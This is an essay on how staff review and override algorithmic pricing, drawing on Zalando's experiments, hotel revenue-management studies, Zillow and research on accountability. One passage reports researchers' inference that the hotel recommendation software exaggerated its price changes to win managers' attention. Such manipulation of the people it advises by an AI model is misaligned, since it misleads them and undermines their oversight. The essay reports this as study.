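*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments at Zalando, where three of the four authors worked. Every week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts, then sets a discount between 0% and 70% without needing anyone's approval. Category managers, who each specialise in a category such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it only with a lower price. Pricing managers then approve these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall level of discounts suits their country. During the study period, human changes covered about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

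A category manager may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But she proposes the same discount in every country, so a coat that sells well in Sweden and badly in Italy might get 40% off in both.

The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, Zalando included only the half of the proposed changes that its software ranked lowest. The ranking compared the expected profit margin at the category manager's price with the margin at the software's price. Huelden and colleagues grouped similar products, so that shoppers switching between them wouldn't distort the comparison, and randomly chose half of the groups. Zalando blocked the managers' discounts in those groups for 15 days and let the rest go through. The managers didn't know about the experiment.

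The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked every human change in the treatment group, whatever its rank. The table shows how blocking affected products for which managers had proposed discounts. For the second experiment, it covers only discounts that the pricing managers had also approved.

| Discounts that Zalando blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
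| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | +14% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

(The price figures are logarithmic approximations. The exact rises are about 36% in the first experiment and 15% in the second.)

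The 237% increase looks so large because these products earned little at the managers' prices. Turning a loss of €100 into a profit of €137 would count as a 237% increase, and part of the sample did lose money on average when the discounts went through. The worst-ranked discounts did the most harm, so the gain per product from blocking discounts was 58% smaller in the better-ranked half of this sample than in the worse-ranked half.

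When Zalando blocked all human overrides, profit on the affected products fell by an estimated 13%, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. The clearest result is for the higher-ranked half of the overrides, where blocking cut profit by about a third. Products with human discounts brought in only about 7% of Zalando's profit, so a 13% fall on those products would cost the company a little under 1% of its total profit.

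The two experiments give different estimates of how much harm the lower-ranked overrides do. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the second experiment had too few products in this group to detect the gain from blocking. But its estimated gain is also far smaller, with a plausible range from −9% to +30%. Percentages of a profit close to zero are hard to compare, and the discounts in the first experiment were about twice as deep, which may account for much of the gap. The second experiment is probably the better guide to ordinary weeks, when the lower-ranked overrides seem to have done only modest harm.

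### Why some overrides helped

The good overrides may reflect private information about fashion, but Huelden and colleagues favour the explanation that managers could break rules the software had to obey. Zalando limits how far the software can move a price from one week to the next, in case a forecast is badly wrong. Suppose the forecast points to a 50% discount but the limit allows only 30%. A manager who proposes 50% gets a high rank because her proposal matches the forecast.

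On that account, some of the best overrides set prices that the software would have chosen itself if Zalando's limits had allowed it. The manager's agreement still made it safer to go past the limit, but the 32% can't all come from facts that the software lacked. Zalando could test this by relaxing the limits for a random set of products and checking whether managers' discounts still raised profit there.

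Huelden and colleagues propose that companies use the ranking to block poor overrides and allow good ones. This might have suited Zalando, but the ranking relies on the software's own forecast, which by definition leaves out private information. At the hotel with the wedding enquiry, the forecast is for an ordinary Saturday, so the employee's €149 would rank near the bottom. A filter that improves decisions on average can still block the overrides that depend most on what only the employee knows.

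Zalando's managers could only cut prices, so the experiments don't measure the value of price increases made by pricing staff elsewhere. Two weeks was also too short to show what happened to the stock that didn't sell at the higher prices. If Zalando later had to clear it at 70% off, the blocked discounts were better than they look.

Nobody at Zalando was deferring to the software, either. Blocking every override simulates staff who have stopped objecting altogether, but under mild pressure, staff would probably keep only their weakest doubts to themselves. The experiments don't show whether managers were more confident about the discounts that the software ranked higher, so the effect of milder pressure on profit is unknown.

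### Hotel managers who knew more than they used

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine European hotels over about 14 months, using almost 6 million daily observations of recommended and actual prices. Most of the hotels were family-run, with about 50 rooms each. An outside company supplied the recommendations. A manager could accept a set of them with one click, but had to open another screen and type in a price to set her own.

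For a given room type and arrival date, the software's recommended price changed about once a week, while managers changed the actual price about once every 35 days. When they did change it, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time. That rose to 95% when the recommendation had changed by more than 10%, although one might expect managers to think hardest about large changes.

Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which attention is costly. Measured as a percentage change, the best price is

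$$p^* = x + y + z,$$

where $x$ is information that only the software has, $y$ is what comes to the manager's mind once she looks at the price, and $z$ is what she could work out with more thought. Looking has one cost and thinking has another. A busy manager leaves the price alone until the recommendation is so far from it that she has to look, then copies the recommendation to save herself the thinking. This is effort at work, not blame, and a manager running a family hotel may have no supervisor to fear.

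The software seems to have adapted to her by exaggerating its recommendations, since its supplier wants her to update prices more often and a larger recommended change is more likely to get her attention. Garcia and colleagues estimate that it exaggerated changes by a factor of about 1.2, so it would recommend a 12% rise if its data justified 10%. Managers appear to have expected this. When they typed in a price of their own, it moved on average by only about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues didn't see the software's code, so they infer the exaggeration from their model. If they are right, a manager who copies a recommended rise exactly is raising the price too far, and one who charges a little less may be correcting for the exaggeration.

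Managers held most of the relevant information by either of Garcia and colleagues' estimates. They write that the software's information explains less than 20% of the variation in the best price and that the managers' information is at least five times as valuable. Their combined estimates for all nine hotels imply a less lopsided split, with about 31% for the software and 69% for the managers.

They made little use of it. The benchmark is the profit a hotel would lose, compared with perfect pricing, if it never changed a price at all. Under the existing arrangement, managers recovered only about 1% to 3% of that loss. In the manuscript that *Management Science* accepted in 2023, Garcia and colleagues estimate that full delegation, with the software setting every price and the managers' knowledge going unused, would recover between 4% and 36%, depending on the hotel. (The journal published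 the article in January 2026. University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* summarises its conclusion without a percentage: full delegation would increase revenue.)

These figures are shares of the loss a hotel would avoid compared with never changing its prices, not increases in revenue. If that loss would be €10,000, the hotel's manager saves it €100 to €300 and the software would save it €400 to €3,600. About 80% of the gain from delegation comes from changing prices more often.

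In the model, software that sets prices on its own recovers a share of the loss equal to its share of the relevant information. The range of 4% to 36% therefore also describes how much of that information the software had at each hotel, and the managers had the remaining 64% to 96%. Delegating still does better because the managers' knowledge hardly ever affected the price, so the hotels would lose little by doing without it.

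Some of this may not have been knowledge. Garcia and colleagues fit their model to the pattern of prices and recommendations, and treat a manager's departures from the software as information. They don't check whether her own prices filled rooms more profitably, so a manager who set prices on a whim would look, in this model, like someone with valuable private information. Huelden and colleagues describe the study more cautiously, referring to information that managers "possess or perceive themselves to have".

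Hotels also had alternatives to full delegation. Garcia and colleagues calculate that keeping the manager would be better than full delegation if changing prices were easy enough and managers knew enough. A hotel could also copy Zalando by letting software change prices by default and having a manager step in for weddings. They don't estimate what that would earn, but there is some support for mixed arrangements in business-to-business sales. *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, used a field experiment and simulations to show that automated and human pricing together can earn more than either alone.

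### Three losses when everyone accepts

When staff accept recommendations they doubt, the first loss is that errors they would have corrected go through. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, an employee with a 98% acceptance rate let through 100 errors that she had suspected. Zalando's higher-ranked overrides suggest that such losses can be real, though its lower-ranked ones show that some suspicions are wrong.

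When employees stop rejecting prices, the company also stops learning anything from their acceptance. Suppose 30 of 200 recommendations are wrong. An employee who speaks freely rejects 18 of the 30, and also 10 of the 170 that are right. Of the 172 prices she accepts, 12 are wrong, so an accepted price has a 7% chance of being wrong, compared with 15% for all recommendations. If she accepts all 200, the chance stays at 15%, and the company has paid for a review that gives it no information. It is even worse off if it still treats her acceptance as approval, because it will believe errors are about half as common as they are, and may widen the range of prices that take effect without review.

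Finally, when staff stop overriding prices, the software loses information it could have learned from. Maxime Cohen, Liting Chen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang analyse this loss in a theoretical paper. CRA, the consultancy where Cohen works, summarises the paper in *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026). An override changes both today's price and the sales figures the software will use to work out tomorrow's. Cohen and his co-authors find that combining human and automated pricing can therefore beat either alone, but only if the human judgement differs enough from the software's to teach it something and isn't so biased that it spoils the software's advantages. Early overrides are valuable mainly because the software learns from them, and later ones mainly because they correct its errors.

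A simple calculation shows why different prices help. Suppose a hotel wants to know how many bookings it loses for each extra euro. Over 20 similar Saturdays the software charges €116 on ten and €120 on the other ten. That tells it very little, since a rainy weekend could easily matter more than a €4 difference. If the hotel instead charges €118 on 15 Saturdays and an employee sets €149 on the other five, the estimate becomes almost seven times as precise. (The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the summed squared distances of the prices from their average, which is 80 in the first case and about 3,604 in the second.)

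The same example shows how overrides can bias the software. If the employee charges €149 only when a wedding party is coming, and the software has no data on weddings, it may predict that ordinary guests will pay €149 too. Her overrides would then make its later recommendations worse.

Even a manager's delay in accepting a recommended price can help a hotel learn how price affects bookings. Recommendations usually rise with demand, so if staff accept each one at once, high prices coincide with busy nights and the effect of price is hard to separate from the effect of demand. When a manager leaves last week's price in place, the hotel can see how guests respond to a price that has not kept up with demand. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022) uses such delays to estimate how sensitive hotel guests are to price.

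Price variation is the easiest of the three losses to replace. A company can have the software try a few prices at random, which shows how guests respond without the bias that comes from staff choosing special occasions. But random prices can't replace information that staff get directly, such as a phone call from a wedding party.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, may have gone further than discouraging overrides. Through Zillow Offers it bought homes, relying heavily on software to estimate their value, and resold them after light repairs. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down $304 million in the third quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for.

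The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Zillow had tried to buy homes faster by raising its offers and limiting its pricing experts' power to change the software's figures. The Journal's sources were people familiar with the business, so its account is weaker evidence than the losses, which Zillow reported itself. Zillow's own explanation was that house prices were much harder to forecast than it had expected.

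The experts might not have prevented the losses. If Zillow deliberately raised its offers, it would have overpaid for many homes even if the software's estimates had been perfect. Executives may have limited the experts only to make sure that the higher offers went out. House-price growth also slowed that summer, and the experts might not have predicted this any better than the software did. A fair test would compare homes for which an expert had wanted to offer less with similar homes for which the expert agreed with the software. If Zillow lost much more money on the first group, the experts knew something useful. Without a comparison like that, we know that Zillow restricted overrides and then lost money, but not whether the restrictions contributed to the losses.

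The experts' position also differed from the hotel employee's. Someone who can no longer change a price isn't deferring, and it is at least clear who made the decision. When a company lets its staff object but discourages them from doing so, it is harder to tell who is responsible.

### When oversight exists mainly on paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used by public bodies, for example by giving an official the final decision. He argues that these policies assume, with little evidence, that people can do the job. In experiments, people often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and they override it in cases where it was right.

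Green then argues that if officials can't oversee the software, requiring them to do so makes it easier to defend without making it safer. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will check it. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official who made the final decision. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it, before they put it into service.

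The moral crumple zone describes where blame lands after a failure. Green adds a reason why an organisation might arrange things that way, or at least be slow to change them. Garcia and colleagues suggest something similar about hotels, though as a remark at the end of their paper and not as a finding. They think firms often sell recommendations instead of fully automated pricing partly because the person who makes the final decision usually takes responsibility for mistakes, while the software's designer largely escapes it. A hotel with poor revenue can't easily tell whether the advice or the management was at fault.

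Green's argument transfers only partly to pricing, because a hotel, unlike a public body, bears most of the cost of its mistakes. The Zalando results also count against a sweeping version of his claim about ability, because some of the managers' overrides clearly helped. But those managers chose where to step in, whereas the kind of oversight Green doubts is closer to being given forty prices and a few minutes to approve them all.

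His argument also counts against relying on more overrides alone to solve deference. An employer would first need to show, as Zalando did, that its staff's objections have value before treating them as a safeguard.

### When fewer overrides mean better prices

Overrides must sometimes fall because the software has improved and staff have less to object to, which is good for the company. A fall can also be good if the software hasn't changed, because staff may have stopped making the kind of change that lost Zalando money in its first experiment.

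The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether the software has improved or the employee has become more cautious about overriding it. The employee in the earlier example reviews 200 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and makes 28 overrides. Suppose she makes 17 the next year. The software may have improved, so that only 10 recommendations are wrong. She is as alert as before, so she catches 6 of them and also rejects 11 good prices. Or the software may be no better, but she has become more cautious, and catches 12 of the 30 errors while rejecting 5 good prices.

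| | Overrides | Prices accepted | Wrong prices among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 28 | 172 | 12 (7%) |
| Second year, better software | 17 | 183 | 4 (2%) |
| Second year, more cautious employee | 17 | 183 | 18 (10%) |

The difference is in the prices she accepted, which companies rarely examine. Looking only at the overrides would be misleading. About 71% of the cautious employee's overrides are right, compared with 35% for the employee whose software improved, because good software leaves fewer real errors to find.

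A company could look for errors among accepted prices by changing a random few of them slightly and comparing the earnings. Zalando has hundreds of thousands of products, so it can learn a lot in two weeks. A hotel that sets forty prices a day would need months and would have to knowingly charge some doubtful prices.

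## Ways of holding pricing staff to account, and how each affects their judgement

A company can't tell from the number of overrides whether its staff are using their judgement, so it has to decide what else to hold them accountable for. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers define accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Companies can hold pricing staff accountable for four main things.

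| What the company judges | What earns a good review | How to earn one without using judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adherence | Accepting recommendations | Accept everything |
| Reasons for overrides | Explaining each override convincingly | Accept everything, or reuse an explanation that worked before |
| Results | Setting prices that earn more | Pick rooms and dates that sell easily, or get lucky |
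| Decision process | Checking the relevant facts and weighing them sensibly | Open every screen and write a tidy note about a decision already made |

### Two employees and one adherence score

Suppose employees A and B each review 1,000 recommendations. A makes 20 overrides, which add $15 each on average, and B makes 150, which add $8 each. A scores higher on adherence, at 98% compared with B's 85%, but B has added $1,200 and A only $300.

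A supervisor who also looks at override quality may still prefer A, because A's overrides are worth nearly twice as much each. But if B's best 20 overrides were as good as A's, B's other 130 would still have added $900, or about $6.92 each. At a wage of $30 an hour, those 130 are worth making if each takes less than about 14 minutes.

Adherence scores usually count a $1 change and a $40 change equally, so an employee with a target has a reason to save her overrides for large changes. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, tested a stricter constraint in forecasting. Participants could adjust a statistical forecast of a product's monthly demand, but for some of them the software rejected any adjustment below a set size. This made their forecasts less accurate, although the researchers had expected it to help because small adjustments are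 often a waste of effort. The restriction reduced unnecessary adjustments, but it also discouraged useful ones and led people to make others too large.

Evidence about bans and forecasts may not apply to adherence targets in pricing. The closest workplace evidence on such targets still comes from the accounts of former naviHealth employees.

### Estimating what an override earned

The example assumes that B's overrides were worth $8 each. A real company can't observe this, because it can't charge the same guest two prices for the same night. Comparing overridden prices with accepted ones doesn't reveal it either, since employees override on unusual days. A Saturday with a wedding might earn more than other Saturdays at the software's price or the employee's.

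The company can get a credible comparison by randomly choosing which overrides to allow. B proposes overrides as usual, and the company applies a random half of them and charges the recommended price for the rest, much as Zalando did when it blocked price changes. The difference in average earnings between the two halves is an estimate of what an override is worth. If B's overrides are as good as the example assumes, the test costs the company $600 for every 1,000 recommendations.

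Even a random test can mislead when there are few overrides. Suppose earnings vary for unrelated reasons, such as the weather, with a standard deviation of $60 per price. If A's 20 overrides are split into two groups of ten, the estimate of their value has a standard error of about $27, while the true value is $15. Her overrides then have a 29% chance of appearing to lose money. For B, the standard error is about $10 and the chance of an apparent loss is 21%. The chance that A's overrides will appear to be worth more in total than B's is 28%.

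The company would need about 1,760 of B's overrides to have an 80% chance of detecting her $8 at the usual 5% significance level. At forty recommendations a day, she would take more than a year to make that many. A would need about two and a half years to make enough for a similar test. But ten employees like B would make 1,500 overrides in five weeks, reducing the standard error to about $3. A company can therefore learn whether its team's overrides help, or whether overrides for local events help, long before it can fairly rank two employees.

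Luck is harder to spot without a random test. If one of a pricing analyst's 20 overrides gained $500 and the other 19 lost about $10.50 each, her total would still be a gain of about $300.

### When employees must explain overrides

Evidence partly supports requiring written reasons, the kind of rule that makes the hotel employee reluctant to object. In an experiment by Goodwin (2000), people could change a statistical forecast, but some had to record a reason first. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against your better judgment*, report that this requirement cut unnecessary and damaging adjustments from 85% to 35% and the median forecast error from 10.0% to 3.6%. According to Goodwin and colleagues, people made as many useful adjustments as before.

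In the threshold rule, having to write a reason makes any override more burdensome, which raises $c$, so it should suppress weak doubts, including some that are right. Useful adjustments may have survived this requirement in Goodwin's experiment because they were for special events that people could foresee. The hotel's wedding party may never book, so the same requirement could stop the employee from acting on the phone call. Participants in the experiment also made far too many changes to begin with, whereas a company whose staff already accept 98% of recommendations has few unnecessary overrides to prevent.

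Fildes and Goodwin suggest that having to write down a reason may make people feel more accountable, make them think, or put them off because it takes extra effort. Accountability may not be essential, because just asking people whether they wished to make an adjustment also reduced unnecessary changes, even though they had no explanation to write. A company could therefore get some of the benefit from a confirmation question, without sending anything to a supervisor.

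Written reasons are also of little use if nobody studies them, because an employee could satisfy a rule requiring them by typing "market conditions" every time. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 120 mostly American forecasters, 68.8% said they recorded reasons for adjustments, but only 52.8% said they ever reviewed whether the adjustments improved accuracy. In the companies the researchers studied, many of the reasons were in unintelligible shorthand, and none of the companies had sorted them into searchable categories.

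Some fear of scrutiny may improve overrides. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examines more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think forecasters make large changes only for good reasons, because senior managers may notice if those changes fail. They suspect that forecasters made some of the small changes just to show that they were doing their jobs. A company that praises staff for "adding value" to the software's prices could encourage more of these small changes.

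Staff sometimes override software even when they need permission to do so. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States, where software scored each call. If the software predicted a high risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They still investigated only 66% of these calls, and 57% of those that the software had flagged by mistake because of a technical fault.

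The workers therefore overrode mistaken flags only slightly more often than flags in general. Some of those families may have needed investigating anyway, since a corrected score could still be fairly high. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could see the underlying records and had learned the job before the software arrived. The study had no comparison group that could override without approval, so it can't show how many objections the rule prevented.

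### Judging results or judging reasoning

Employees judged by results have a reason to risk overriding the software, because a successful override can bring them credit. Tetlock and Mellers similarly argue that an intelligence analyst who takes an unpopular position may suffer at first, but a system that rewards accuracy can compensate her later if she was right.

People can also manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers cite the food company H. J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services before receiving them, which cost the company money. A hotel employee with a similar bonus could discount next month's rooms to bring bookings into this month's figures.

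Judging staff by results may also make them defer more to the software. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people held accountable for events outside their control may stick to the consensus, as fund managers sometimes do, because a firm can't easily dismiss everyone. In a pricing department, the software's recommendation is the obvious consensus. But *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that managers may overestimate how much the user of an intelligent system contributed, and so blame her for bad results when she was right to trust the system.

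A company that judges the decision process asks an employee what she checked and why she chose her price, whether it was the software's or her own. The main support for this approach is Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They conclude that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it. It also helps if they don't know the listener's views and the listener cares more about how they decided than about a particular result.

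Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that people at work usually know whom they answer to. If a supervisor has spent a year promoting the pricing software, staff can guess which explanation she wants to hear. Tetlock and Mellers add that process reviews can turn into rituals in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. An employee could write "checked demand, recommendation reasonable" forty times a morning after only glancing at the booking data.

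Some of the most direct tests of how accountability affects people's use of automation come from simulated flying. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a task in which students monitored gauges with help from a program that occasionally gave wrong instructions. They knew that the gauges, unlike the program, were always right, but on average they followed 3.92 of the program's six wrong instructions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer such errors, and overlooked fewer problems that the program had missed, when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

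Accuracy is a result, but participants in the experiment only had to check the gauges to be accurate, so judging their accuracy amounted to judging whether they had checked. Pricing is very different, because no gauge shows the hotel employee that €149 is right. The experiment therefore supports holding her to account for looking at the bookings and enquiries more than for how many rooms she sells.

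Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on pilots in a flight simulation and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students held accountable.

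These experiments used simple aids, and evidence from current AI systems doesn't yet settle the question. Wiles and colleagues varied the AI's label but not how the managers' review would be judged. Dharanikota and Ilango's trial isn't designed to compare judging people by their results with judging them by their reasoning.

### Practical changes, their costs and the evidence

A company could require reasons for a random sample of acceptances as well as for overrides. It should tell staff in advance that it may ask about any price, but choose the sample only after they have decided. Otherwise they will check only the prices in the sample. If A had to explain 5% of her 980 acceptances at three minutes each, she would spend about two and a half hours on this every five weeks, and the reviewer would need time as well.

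Requiring staff to explain a 5% sample of acceptances, as well as every override, would expose more bad acceptances. But it would barely reduce the extra work of overriding, because staff would still have to explain every override and only one acceptance in 20. The company could remove that difference by sampling only 5% of overrides too, but it would then lose most of the explanations that contain new facts. Goodwin's experiment doesn't test this proposal because it required reasons only for changes.

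Protecting employees whose well-reasoned overrides fail would reduce $O$, the blame for a failed override. In the earlier example, reducing $O$ from 5 to 1 lowers the confidence an employee needs to override the software from about 92% to 75%. However, some careless employees will escape blame by writing well. Reviewers who know that the rooms stayed empty may judge the reasoning too harshly, so they should assess it before the results are in.

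The evidence for this protection is indirect. Fildes and Goodwin recommend reviewing large forecast errors without an atmosphere of blame, but didn't test this. Artinger and colleagues' survey found fewer defensive decisions in teams that treated failure as something to learn from, though it can't show that the attitude caused the difference.

The person who reviews overrides shouldn't earn more when staff accept more recommendations. RealPage's settlement already forbids such rewards for its own employees. An independent reviewer costs money and may know less about the software or the building. Adensamer and colleagues offer a prototype tool, Vera, that helps organisations map who is responsible for what and find conflicts of interest. An organisation could use it to discover that a reviewer's bonus depends on staff accepting recommendations, but it seems no one has tested whether removing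 the bonus would improve prices.

The company could also have employees write down their own price before they see the software's recommendation. Unlike when recommendations are withheld, they would still see the software's figure before making their final choice. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 estimates would take more than eight hours, so a random sample of 100, which would take 50 minutes, would be more practical. None of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied had forecasters make an independent forecast first.

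Having staff record their own estimate before they see the software's recommendation is the best tested of the four changes, though not in pricing. The experiments that McLaughlin and Spiess cite and the follow-up study of radiologists suggest that judging first makes people follow recommendations less and may soften the blame for rejecting one. Following software less helps only if the employee's own estimates are good. A recorded estimate also gives supervisors a new reason to blame her. If she writes €149 and then accepts €118, a supervisor can see that she suspected the error and let it through. That may encourage her to speak up, or it may lead her to record her guess at the software's price instead of her own estimate.

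### Rewarding the use of AI

Some employers now consider AI use in performance reviews. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shop software company Shopify, told staff in a published memo that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. In November 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta would make the results employees achieved with AI a core expectation in its 2026 reviews.

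Neither policy rewards employees for agreeing with a recommendation, so neither is a compliance metric in the sense that matters for pricing. If the hotel employee opened the software every morning, studied all forty recommendations and rejected ten, she would score 100% on use and 75% on adherence. Rewarding use gives her a reason to open the software but no extra reason to accept its recommendations, so her threshold for disagreeing stays the same. She could also earn the reward by opening the software without reading the recommendations.

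A company that measures use of pricing software by counting accepted recommendations can't distinguish an employee who studies a price and rejects it from one who never opened the software. Managers can also confuse use with agreement by treating every objection as resistance to AI. To reward use alone, a hotel could record whether an employee looked at the forecast before deciding, and leave her final price out of that part of the review.
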